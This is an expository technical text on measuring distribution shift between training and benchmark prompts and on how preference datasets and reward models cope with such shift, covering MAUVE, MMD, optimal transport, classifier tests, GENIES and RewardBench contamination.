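The training also differed. A few examples in a prompt mostly draw out what a base model already knows, whereas Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter of models that had already been instruction-tuned, for five passes over groups of between about 76 and 1,200 items. This training had less existing knowledge to draw out and could more easily make the models worse. On MATH, training on the benchmark's own solutions lowered every model's score, so they used correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models instead. A fairer comparison would sort the same items by both human labels and IRT, hold out part of each group, and report the gain over the untuned model alongside the share of the gap recovered.

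## Measuring the distance between two whole sets of prompts

Topic, format and difficulty profiles each describe a property that the analyst chose in advance. A whole-set measure gives a single number for how far apart two sets of prompts are, whatever the difference is. Most of these measures come from statistics, machine translation or the evaluation of generated text, and their inventors mostly tested them in those fields rather than on prompts. In the formulas below, x₁ … xₙ are prompts sampled from the training data (P), and y₁ … yₘ are prompts sampled from the benchmark (Q).

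### MAUVE

Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe a measure for comparing text written by models with text written by people. Applied to prompts, it has four steps:

1. Embed every prompt in both samples.
2. Pool the vectors and divide them into k clusters. Each sample then becomes a profile, p or q, giving the share of its prompts in each cluster.
3. Mix the two profiles in every proportion, R_λ = λp + (1−λ)q with λ between 0 and 1, and compute KL(p‖R_λ) and KL(q‖R_λ). Plotting one against the other gives a curve.
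4. Replace each divergence d by exp(−c·d), where c is a positive constant, so that the whole curve fits into a square with sides of length 1. MAUVE is the area under it.

A cluster that is empty in one sample would make ordinary KL divergence infinite, but it is never empty in the mixture. MAUVE therefore lies between 0 and 1. Higher values mean more similar sets, and only identical profiles score 1. Pillutla and colleagues prove that MAUVE is symmetric, so the order of the sets doesn't matter.

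If the clusters are the five categories from the earlier topic example, MAUVE is 0.98 with c = 1 and 0.69 with c = 5. Changing c never changes the order in which MAUVE ranks several datasets, but it can make the same shift look trivial or large. According to the documentation of the *MAUVE* software, the score is therefore best used for relative comparisons with identical settings, and its absolute value means little.

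According to the documentation, each side should also have at least a few thousand texts, because small samples inflate the score and make it vary more between runs. Many benchmarks, including IFEval, IFBench and MBPP, are smaller than that.

The error also depends on the number of clusters, k. For a close relative of MAUVE computed from the same curve, Pillutla and colleagues show that the expected error with sample size n is at most about √(k/n) + k/n + 1/k, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first two terms grow with k because each cluster holds fewer prompts, which makes its share harder to estimate. The last term shrinks because more clusters preserve more detail. The software sets k to a tenth of the sample size, so small samples get coarser clusters, which may be why they look too similar. If the analyst fixes k instead, small samples can look too different, because chance differences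 between the shares grow as the sample shrinks.

The area under a transformed curve is hard to explain to readers. Pillutla and colleagues also tried simpler summaries, including one that uses only the curve's midpoint, where the mixture contains equal parts of both distributions. With KL divergence, this summary is Jensen–Shannon divergence. In their experiments, all the summaries based on this family of divergences gave the same ranking of the models, so an analyst loses little by clustering the prompts and reporting Jensen–Shannon divergence.

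### The depth-based score

A different approach is to measure how typical the benchmark items are of the training data. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, define the depth of a text as 2 minus its average cosine distance from the training items. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so this comes to

D(x) = 1 + average of cos(x, xᵢ)

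A deep text resembles much of the training set, while a shallow one is an outlier. The score is

Δ = Pr[D(x) ≤ D(y)]

which is the chance that a random benchmark item y is at least as deep as a random training item x. Suppose four training items have depths of 1.10, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40, and four benchmark items have depths of 1.05, 1.15, 1.25 and 1.35. The benchmark item is at least as deep in 6 of the 16 possible pairs, so Δ is 0.375.

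Without any shift, Δ is about 0.5. Lower values mean benchmark items are less typical of the training data than the training items are. Δ can exceed 0.5 when a narrow benchmark sits near the centre of a varied training set. Swapping the sets changes the result because depth is measured relative to one of them.

Two different sets of prompts can still score 0.5. *A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (2015) points out that the test behind the score is sure to detect a difference in large samples only if the true score differs from 0.5. For example, suppose the training data is half code and half essays, with both halves equally varied, and the benchmark is all code. The centre of the training data lies midway between code and essays, so both are equally deep and the score Δ is 0.5. If depth is measured relative to the benchmark instead, and every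 essay is shallower than every code prompt, the score is 0.25.

The score has this blind spot because it compares the two sets along a single direction. If all vectors have length 1, a text's average cosine similarity to the training set is its dot product with the set's mean vector, so differences along other directions do not affect the score. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that any reduction to one dimension loses information, and recommend using depth with other tools. *Are Made and Missed Different?* (2024), a statistical analysis of basketball shots, notes that even a low score on this test is ambiguous, because it can indicate either a moved centre or a wider spread.

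That analysis also gives the standard error of the score when there is no shift, √((1/n + 1/m)/12), a result first proved for one-dimensional data. *On the limiting distributions of multivariate depth-based rank sum statistics* (2007) provides the theory for several dimensions, for which earlier applications had relied on a conjecture. The formula in Seegmiller and Preum's 2023 paper leaves out the factor of 12.

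With 500 texts on each side, the standard error should be 0.018, but the test statistics in the 2023 paper imply about 0.009. The numbers fit a version of the score that ranks items within the two samples combined, which the paper presents as equivalent. With samples of equal size, that version moves every score halfway towards 0.5 and halves the standard error. The paper's score of 0.406 for machine-generated examples against human-written ones would then correspond to about 0.31 by the formula above. The shift is highly significant either way, but anyone comparing a new score with published ones needs to know which version produced them.

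### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity between the two sets with the similarity inside each:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The function k, called a kernel, measures the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|u−v|²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.60 between two training prompts, 0.70 between two benchmark prompts and 0.55 between a training prompt and a benchmark prompt, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. MMD is the square root of this, about 0.45.

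MMD is symmetric, equals 0 for identical distributions, and can't exceed √2 with a Gaussian kernel. The usual estimate of MMD² leaves out the comparison of each prompt with itself, so its expected value is exactly 0 when there is no shift, but individual estimates can be slightly negative. Since MMD needs no clusters, it is often more practical than MAUVE for a benchmark of a few hundred items.

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. If k is cosine similarity, MMD² is the squared distance between the mean vectors of the two sets (again with vectors of length 1). Two sets with the same mean then score 0, even if one covers a single topic and the other is spread evenly around it. A Gaussian kernel can detect such differences, but the result depends on its width σ. If σ is very small, no two different prompts count as similar, and if it is very large, the kernel captures little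 beyond the means. Analysts often set σ to the median distance between the pooled vectors, and repeating the measurement at half and double that value is a useful check.

### Optimal transport

Cluster-based measures like MAUVE count every change of cluster equally. A benchmark about Python dictionaries and one about Latin poetry could be equally far from training data about Python lists, as long as the clusters are separate. Optimal transport takes the distance between the topics into account. It finds the cheapest way of moving the training sample onto the benchmark sample:

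W = minimum of Σ γᵢⱼ · d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here d is a distance between two embeddings and γᵢⱼ is the weight moved from training item i to benchmark item j. Each training item starts with a weight of 1/n and each benchmark item must end up with 1/m. When the two samples are the same size, this means finding the best one-to-one matching.

| Distance | Benchmark prompt 1 | Benchmark prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
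| Training prompt 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Training prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Matching each training prompt with the benchmark prompt of the same number gives an average distance of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.20. The other matching gives 0.55, so W, the smaller of the two, is 0.20. W is symmetric whenever d is, and it ranges from 0 to the largest possible value of d, which is 2 for cosine distance. The matching also shows which training prompts correspond to which benchmark prompts.

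The transport cost between two random halves of one dataset won't be 0, because few prompts have an exact duplicate in the other half. In a varied dataset, the closest available match may be quite far away. A raw transport cost is therefore hard to interpret without the cost between random halves as a baseline.

Pillutla and colleagues also found that transport costs can rank texts wrongly. In their tests on GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, the medium-sized model scored worse than the small one on raw transport cost under one method of generating text. Longer model text also scored as more human-like, although its quality declines with length. The Fréchet distance, which treats each set of embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the centres and spreads, also got the length trend wrong. Clustering the embeddings before computing the transport cost corrected both trends, although some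 other rankings still differed from human judgments. These tests used generated passages, but length could also distort comparisons between training and benchmark prompts, which often differ in length.

### Perplexity as a distance

One measure of shift is the perplexity of the benchmark prompts under a model fine-tuned on the training prompts. Its minimum is 1, and higher values indicate more shift. The measure is asymmetric. For example, a model trained on varied user requests may predict textbook questions well even though a model trained on textbook questions predicts user requests badly.

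Its main weakness shows up when the logarithm of perplexity, the average loss, is split into two parts:

expected loss on Q = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P̂)

P̂ is the distribution that the fine-tuned model has learned, and H(Q) is the entropy of the benchmark prompts, which measures how unpredictable they are even to a perfect model of the benchmark. Only the second part is a distance. Prompts that follow a fixed template have low entropy, so their perplexity can be low even if the training data contained nothing like them.

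To remove most of the entropy, the analyst can train a second model on prompts from the benchmark's own distribution and subtract its loss on held-out benchmark prompts. This is a matched-training control used for measuring distance. Here are two hypothetical benchmarks, with losses in nats per token:

| | Loss after tuning on training prompts | Perplexity | Loss after tuning on benchmark prompts | Difference |
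|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templated benchmark | 2.10 | 8.2 | 1.90 | 0.20 |
| Varied benchmark | 3.00 | 20.1 | 2.95 | 0.05 |

The varied benchmark has more than twice the perplexity of the templated one, but by this measure it is much closer to the training data. The control has to be trained on benchmark prompts, and 300 are hardly enough. Both models must start from the same base model and be trained on the same amount of data.

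In Seegmiller and Preum's study of WildChat prompts, perplexity averaged 0.0075 between different user groups and 0.0086 for random pairs, so by this measure prompts from different groups were slightly closer than random ones. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these values must be on some other scale, which makes them hard to compare with those from other studies.

### N-gram overlap

The n-gram filters described earlier look for single leaked items, but n-gram overlap can also serve as a similarity score for whole sets. BLEU, which researchers originally developed to compare machine translations with human ones, is the version that Seegmiller and Preum use:

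BLEU = B · (g₁ · g₂ · g₃ · g₄)^¼

Each gₙ is the share of n-grams in the scored set that also occur in the reference set, with a limit on how often a repeated n-gram can count. The penalty B lowers the score when the scored set is shorter than the reference set. If the shares for n = 1 to 4 are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and there is no penalty, BLEU is 0.37.

BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more shared wording. Swapping the two sets can change the score, because the shares of matching n-grams are calculated out of only one set's total. Two sets with no shift between them can score well below 1. In the WildChat study, random pairs averaged only 0.57. Repeated templates can dominate the score, since a thousand copies of one long instruction contain many identical n-grams.

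Like the n-gram filters, BLEU also misses paraphrases. When Pillutla and colleagues computed MAUVE from shared three-token sequences instead of embeddings, it agreed only weakly with human judgements of generated text. However, this version was so slow that they ran it on only 800 texts, well below the recommended sample size, which may partly explain the weak agreement.

### The classifier test

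The most direct test of whether two sets differ is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The analyst takes equal numbers of training and benchmark prompts, labels each with its source, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. The test is symmetric, because swapping the labels doesn't change how often the classifier is right.

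Accuracy also gives a lower bound on the size of the shift. The best possible classifier assigns every prompt to the set in which it is more common, and with balanced sets its accuracy is

best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation (TV) between the two distributions is 0.40 in the five-category example, so a classifier that saw only a prompt's category could reach 70% accuracy. No real classifier can beat the best possible one, so an accuracy of a implies that TV is at least 2a − 1.

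Suppose a classifier gets 56% of 2,000 balanced held-out prompts right. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points, so the result is more than five standard errors above chance and the two sets surely differ. But 2 × 0.56 − 1 is only 0.12, so the test shows a total variation of about 0.12, and after allowing for sampling error the safe claim is nearer 0.08. A paper could correctly call this "a highly significant distribution shift", but readers could easily imagine a much larger difference than the test has shown.

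| Held-out prompts | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Standard errors above chance | Minimum TV implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 56% | 1.1 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 51% | 0.35 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 80% | 2.8 | 10.6 | 0.60 |

The result in the third row is more statistically significant than the one in the first, although it implies a far smaller shift. With enough prompts, almost any two real datasets will differ significantly, so a significant result doesn't show whether the shift is large enough to matter.

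The true total variation may also be much larger than the bound. An accuracy of 56% could mean that the sets nearly match, or that the classifier was too weak or had too little data. Someone who wants to argue that a shift is *small* therefore needs to show that several strong classifiers fail to tell the sets apart, preferably classifiers that can detect a known shift of the same size.

A classifier can reach high accuracy without detecting any difference in content. If every benchmark prompt starts with the word "Question:" and no training prompt does, that word alone is enough for 100% accuracy. Repeated prompts, such as those in Olmo 3's SFT data, can also inflate accuracy if copies fall on both sides of the split, because the classifier may have memorised them. All copies of a prompt need to go on the same side.

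A classifier that outputs probabilities can also estimate how much more common prompts like a given one are in the benchmark than in the training data. If the two sets are balanced and the classifier gives a prompt probability s of coming from the benchmark, the estimate is s/(1 − s). Reading the prompts with the highest and lowest ratios shows what the classifier relies on. Pillutla and colleagues used such ratios as another way to estimate MAUVE, but found them slightly worse than clustering for choosing between settings of a text generator.

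### Baselines and calibration

The random-split baseline has to use the same embedding model, settings and sample sizes as the real comparison. Computing a separate baseline for each dataset also helps, because random halves of a varied dataset are farther apart than those of a uniform one. Suppose the transport cost is 0.35 between two random samples of the training data, 0.10 between two random samples of the benchmark, and 0.38 between the two datasets. Subtracting the average of the two baselines from 0.38 leaves about 0.16, while subtracting the training baseline alone leaves 0.03, which would look like almost no shift.

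Seegmiller and Preum drew their baseline pairs from all English WildChat prompts. The pairs' average MAUVE of 0.96 is a reasonable baseline for comparing time periods or user groups within WildChat, but not for comparing a mathematics benchmark with an SFT set.

Equal sample sizes prevent the larger set from looking different just because it has more rare prompts. With a benchmark of 300 items, the analyst can draw 300 training prompts, compute the measure, and repeat this a hundred times with new draws. The spread of the results shows how much the measure depends on which training prompts were drawn. If the benchmark stands for a wider use, it needs resampling too. In Seegmiller and Preum's 2023 tests, twenty repeated draws of 500 texts from each of two collections gave depth scores with a standard deviation of 0.009, around a true value of 0.412. The analyst can also test MMD, transport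 cost or the depth score for significance without a standard error formula, by shuffling the source labels and recomputing the measure many times.

Results should also hold across several embedding models. Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE ranked text generators almost identically with embeddings from GPT-2 and from a quite different model, RoBERTa, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Averaged word vectors did about as well, although they ignore word order. Results for prompts were less consistent in the WildChat study, where Seegmiller and Preum embedded the prompts with the same models they fine-tuned. For prompts from later months, the average depth score was 0.496 with Llama 3 8B, almost the same as the random baseline of 0.499, but 0.418 and 0.405 with the two Qwen models. An analyst with only the Llama embeddings could have concluded that there was hardly any shift.

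To see how much of a distance comes from superficial cues, the analyst can train a second classifier on only prompt length and the presence of stock phrases. If it also reaches 56%, the first classifier's result doesn't show a difference in content. The analyst can then remove fixed wrappers such as "Question:", match the two samples on length, and measure the distance that remains. Longer prompts often contain more constraints, so length can be part of the real shift, and it is best to report the distance before and after matching. Long prompts also need to be checked for truncation. The example in the *MAUVE* documentation cuts every text at 256 tokens, which would drop a question that follows a long pasted document.

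A calibration series turns an abstract distance into something readers can picture. The analyst replaces a known share of a fresh training sample with benchmark prompts, say 25%, 50% and 100%, and measures each mixture against the original training data. For the profiles in the five-category example, without sampling error, this gives:

| Share replaced by benchmark prompts | TV | Jensen–Shannon (nats) | MAUVE (c = 5) |
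|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.099 | 0.69 |

Total variation rises in proportion to the share of training prompts replaced, as would MMD and transport cost. Jensen–Shannon divergence falls to about a quarter when the share is halved. MAUVE hardly moves at first and then drops steeply, so sampling noise can hide small shifts. Here a MAUVE score of 0.97 represents half as much replacement as a score of 0.69, which few readers would guess from the numbers. Researchers can use such a series to report a third dataset's distance as the percentage of training prompts that would have to be replaced to produce the same distance. A measure that doesn't rise steadily along the series is unsuitable for that pair of datasets.

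Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, built a related series by translating a growing share of each English text into another language. They also used KL divergence between word frequencies to compare complete translations with an English pretraining corpus. KL divergence clearly separated English from the other languages but couldn't finely distinguish the distant ones. Measures often lose resolution at large distances. A classifier already at 99% accuracy can't show that one benchmark is further away than another, but transport cost still can.

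Yauney and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on a single measure. They compared tasks from BIG-bench Lite with two pretraining corpora using word frequencies, MAUVE, cosine similarity and perplexity, and found no significant correlation between any two of these types of measure. MAUVE and the highest cosine similarity are both similarity scores, so they would be expected to correlate positively, but their correlation was −0.48 for one corpus and −0.38 for the other. There were too few tasks to rule out moderate agreement, and the study used pretraining text rather than instruction data. Still, an analyst who chose a measure after seeing the results would clearly have a good deal of freedom over what to conclude.

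### Choosing a measure

Symmetric measures, like resemblance, depend on how much unrelated material the training data contains. If code makes up a tenth of the training data and all of the benchmark, total variation is at least 0.9 and a good classifier can reach 95% accuracy, even if the code prompts on both sides come from the same distribution. Comparing the benchmark with only the code prompts in the training data would show whether the code prompts differ.

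| Question | Suitable measure | Value without shift | Symmetric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two sets differ at all? | Classifier test | 50% accuracy | Yes | A trivial cue can be enough |
| How different is the mix of prompts? | MAUVE, or Jensen–Shannon divergence on the same clusters | Near 1 for MAUVE, near 0 for Jensen–Shannon | Yes | Needs thousands of prompts, and depends on the settings |
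| Do two small sets differ in any respect? | MMD with a Gaussian kernel | About 0 | Yes | Depends on the kernel width |
| How far apart are sets that barely overlap? | Optimal transport | The random-split cost, which is above 0 | Yes | Can misjudge texts of different lengths |
| Are benchmark items typical of the training data? | Depth-based score | 0.5 | No | Compares the sets along one direction only |
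| How well does the training data prepare a model to predict the prompts? | Perplexity, minus the loss of a matched-training control | About 0 for the difference in loss | No | Depends on pretraining, and needs many benchmark prompts |
| Do the sets share wording? | BLEU or another n-gram score | The random-split score, which is below 1 | No | Misses paraphrases, and templates can dominate |
| Does the training data contain what the benchmark tests? | Coverage, item by item | The coverage of held-out training items | No | Depends on the similarity threshold |

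## Shift in preference data and reward models

Two preference datasets can share every prompt and still teach a reward model different things, because the answers or the verdicts may differ.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). To train it, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that turns the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

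P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. On a benchmark of pairs, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50%.

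The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither, so training doesn't put answers to different prompts on a common scale.

With v for the verdict, the probability of a pair splits like that of a single answer:

P(x, y₁, y₂, v) = P(x) P(y₁, y₂|x) P(v|x, y₁, y₂)

Prompt shift changes the first factor, response shift changes the second, and labelling shift changes the third. For paired data, response shift includes changes in how the two answers differ. For example, the training pairs may contain one fluent answer and one garbled one, while the benchmark pairs contain two fluent answers, one of which has a subtle error.

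### Measuring each shift

The prompt distances already described work here without changes. For responses, length is the easiest property to compare. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, give these figures for six preference datasets, with lengths in tokens:

| Dataset | Mean prompt length | Mean length of chosen answer | Chosen answer is longer | Basis of the verdict |
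|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 162 | 56 | 59% | People choosing one of two answers |
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | 56% | Graded preferences from several people |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | 56% | GPT-4 ratings on several dimensions |
| Anthropic Harmless | 149 | 38 | 43% | People choosing one of two answers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 61 | 82 | 38% | Which answer is safer |
| RAIL | 137 | 47 | 34% | Several responsible-AI criteria |

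A reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right 59% of the time on Anthropic Helpful and 34% of the time on RAIL (fourth column). Chosen answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, but this rule would be almost equally accurate on both.

The models that wrote the answers are also worth listing. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes a collection of about 82,000 pairs for training reward models. Llama models wrote both answers in 73% of the pairs, and another reward model, ArmoRM, picked the winners. Human annotators judged only about 17%. Running the classifier test on the answers can reveal differences in style that such a list misses.

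To compare quality gaps, an analyst can score both answers in every pair with a reward model trained on neither dataset, then compare the distributions of score differences between the datasets. But the reward model may also be affected by distribution shift. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. They suspected distribution shift and lowered the smaller model's scores by hand. For code, counting bugs gives a more objective measure of the gap. In one set of programs that Clymer and colleagues built, the better answer has one bug and the worse one has at least four.

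Measuring labelling shift requires annotators from both teams to label the same sample of pairs, ideally drawn from both datasets, with each team following its own instructions. Suppose two annotators from the same team agree on 80% of the pairs and two from different teams agree on 70%. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.6 within teams and 0.4 between them. The within-team figure is a necessary baseline because the 70% alone could reflect careless labelling. Agreement between the teams' majority verdicts also limits how well a reward model trained on one team's labels can predict the other's. If those verdicts match on 75% of pairs, a model that reproduces one team's majority perfectly will score 75% against the other's.

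Published studies rarely measure agreement on shared pairs. Le and colleagues, for example, only describe how the labelling rules of their datasets differ. Clymer and colleagues come closer by having a student judge samples from seven of their datasets. The student agreed with at least 96% of the recorded choices in each of six datasets, but with only 14 of 23 (61%) in the seventh. There, the "preferred" answer was the Reddit comment with more upvotes, so matching the recorded choices meant predicting votes rather than judging quality.

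### Controlled studies from 2023 and 2024

The early experiments tried to change one part of the pair at a time. Their models are now old, and the largest had about 30 billion parameters, so the experimental designs are more useful today than the exact effect sizes.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on pairs of summaries in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, a study from Scale AI. Each prompt was the text to summarise. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

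| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, over three times as much as translating the prompt, and made the model more overconfident. Randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words also did more harm in the responses than in the prompt. However, the researchers doubted that the original preference labels still held after heavy corruption. Translation may also blur the difference between two summaries, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from damaged test items.

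One possible reason for the difference is that the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so if an unfamiliar prompt raises or lowers both scores equally, the effect cancels. Another, less reassuring possibility is that the model hardly used the prompt. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy fell less than they expected even with completely random prompts. A model that ignored the source text would be unaffected by prompt shift, but it would also give a high score to a fluent summary of the wrong article.

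They also tried to detect shifted pairs from the reward scores alone, using the energy score −ln(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). It ranked a random shifted pair as more unusual than a random unshifted one 73% of the time for translated responses and 63% for translated prompts, where chance is 50%. This is too weak to screen individual pairs. There is little reason to expect the energy score to be reliable, because it depends on the level of the two rewards, while the training loss constrains only their difference.

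Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, asked whether a separate reward model copes with shift better than one obtained through DPO. A language model tuned with DPO implies a reward for any answer:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the probability of the answer under the tuned model, π_ref is its probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, and tuning raises the log-probability of answer A by 6 and lowers that of B by 4. The rewards are then 0.6 and −0.4. The difference is again 1, which gives A a 73% chance of being preferred.

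The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on the others and on three more, using base models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, it won over 90%. They report an average drop of 3% and a maximum of 7% for the implicit model, apparently measured against the explicit one.

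To isolate prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, using the same labellers for both. To isolate response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the test answers with ones generated by a Llama 3 model before and after further preference training, which GPT-4 judged using UltraFeedback's procedure. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. The first test does not fully isolate prompt shift, because summaries of news articles also differ from summaries of Reddit posts. In the second, the new answers may also have been closer in quality than the originals and therefore harder to rank.

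The difference affected training too. The team continued to tune a 2-billion-parameter model on new prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label its answers. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval started at 10.1%, and after two rounds it was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

### GENIES: shifts chosen to expose shortcuts

Clymer and colleagues built 69 shifts and kept the 15 that standard fine-tuning handled badly as the GENIES benchmark. They report differential elicitation:

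DE = (S − Z) / T

S is the test accuracy of a reward model tuned on the training side of the shift. T is the accuracy of a model tuned on the test side, which serves as a matched-training control. Z is the accuracy of the untuned language model when it picks the answer with the lower perplexity. If S is 70%, T is 95% and Z is 50%, DE is 0.21.

The table compares LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, with Mass Mean Shift. Mass Mean Shift averages the model's internal activations separately for good and bad answers, then uses the direction between the two averages to evaluate new answers.

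| Shift | Fine-tuning | Mass Mean Shift | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard instructions | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Easy to hard programming | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| English to Spanish answers | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.21 |
| Low-quality to high-quality answers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Short to long answers | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

In the short-to-long shift, the better answer is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. Random choice is right half the time and has a DE of 0.52, so a fine-tuned model with a DE of zero must have picked the wrong answer in nearly every pair. It had learned to choose the shorter answer. For most shifts, replacing about six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution changed the result completely, but here the model still chose shorter answers even when 10% of the training examples favored longer ones.

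Averaged over the 15 shifts, fine-tuning had a DE of 0.04 and Mass Mean Shift had a DE of 0.12; the ceiling was 0.48. When trained and tested on the same side of a shift, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% compared with 86%. Someone choosing between them by accuracy within one dataset would therefore have chosen fine-tuning, which transferred less well.

Across all 69 shifts, the fine-tuned reward model agreed with the lower-perplexity choice on 70% of test items and was right on only 66%. The researchers' own check gave little support to the obvious explanation, that the model had learned perplexity as a shortcut. GENIES is a poor guide to how often reward models fail, because the researchers selected its 15 shifts for the failures they produced. Many of the other shifts caused little trouble. For example, a model tuned to judge Python programs reached 87% of its attainable accuracy on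 US history questions.

### Reward models trained on weak labels

Some developers want a weaker model to supply preference labels for a stronger one, because people may be unable to judge what future systems produce. Le and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained this way works on other preference datasets. They split each training set in half and trained a small "teacher" reward model, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the original labels of one half. The teacher then labelled the other half to train an 8-billion-parameter "student". They tested each student on its own dataset and on two others it had not been trained on, from the same broad category (helpfulness or harmlessness).

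They report three measures, all in points of accuracy:

raw gain = student − teacher, on the training dataset

out-of-distribution gain = student − teacher, on another dataset

net transfer = out-of-distribution gain − any loss against the teacher on the training dataset

Net transfer penalises a student that improves on other datasets but gets worse on the one it was trained on. With one labelling method, SEAM, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points behind it on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer of −5.72.

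The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, starts from the idea that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal representations towards quirks of one dataset. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving the final-layer activations on the answer's tokens away from those of a frozen copy of the original model:

total loss = preference loss + λ · mean squared distance from the frozen copy

Here are the Llama accuracies after training on HelpSteer3, with a final row for models trained directly on each test dataset.

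| Accuracy in % | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, plain training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model with HelpSteer3's original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Large model trained on the test dataset | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The plain student looks reasonably accurate on HelpSteer3 but is barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Its gain over the teacher was still about as large on Anthropic Helpful (1.5 points) as on its own dataset (1.7). In the full results, plain students beat their teachers on another dataset in 22 of 24 cases, sometimes by less than a point, so the gains do not vanish on other datasets. But the teacher transfers so badly that beating it is weak evidence that the student is good, so the raw accuracies and the matched-training control are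 more informative than the three gains.

The control also shows that weak labels cause only a small part of the problem. Averaged over all the transfers, a plain student scored 6.37 points below a large model trained on the test dataset. Of that gap, 5.22 points remained when the large model learned from the original labels of the training dataset, and weak labelling accounted for the other 1.15. ANCHOR cut the loss from weak labelling to 0.23 points but did not recover the 5.22 points lost by moving between preference datasets.

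ANCHOR was best or tied on 41 of 60 comparisons of the three measures. In one of its failures, a Qwen student that moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful scored 2.6 points below its teacher. Penalising changes to the weights instead of the activations worked better on UltraFeedback and worse on Anthropic Helpful. Results improved each time the researchers weakened the penalty, down to the smallest λ they tried, so the best setting may be weaker still. Because prompts, answers and labelling rules all differ between these datasets, Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference causes the loss.

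### RewardBench and its overlap with training data

RewardBench, released in 2024, became the standard test for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In October 2024 a 27-billion-parameter model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues led its ranking. While they were writing their report, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

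The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B generated both the user requests and the answers. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran the team's n-gram script on their data, removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released a corrected version. They also ran it on two other widely used datasets.

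| Dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 (23%) |
| Skywork, corrected | 445 | 460 (15%) |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 (27%) |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 (13%) |

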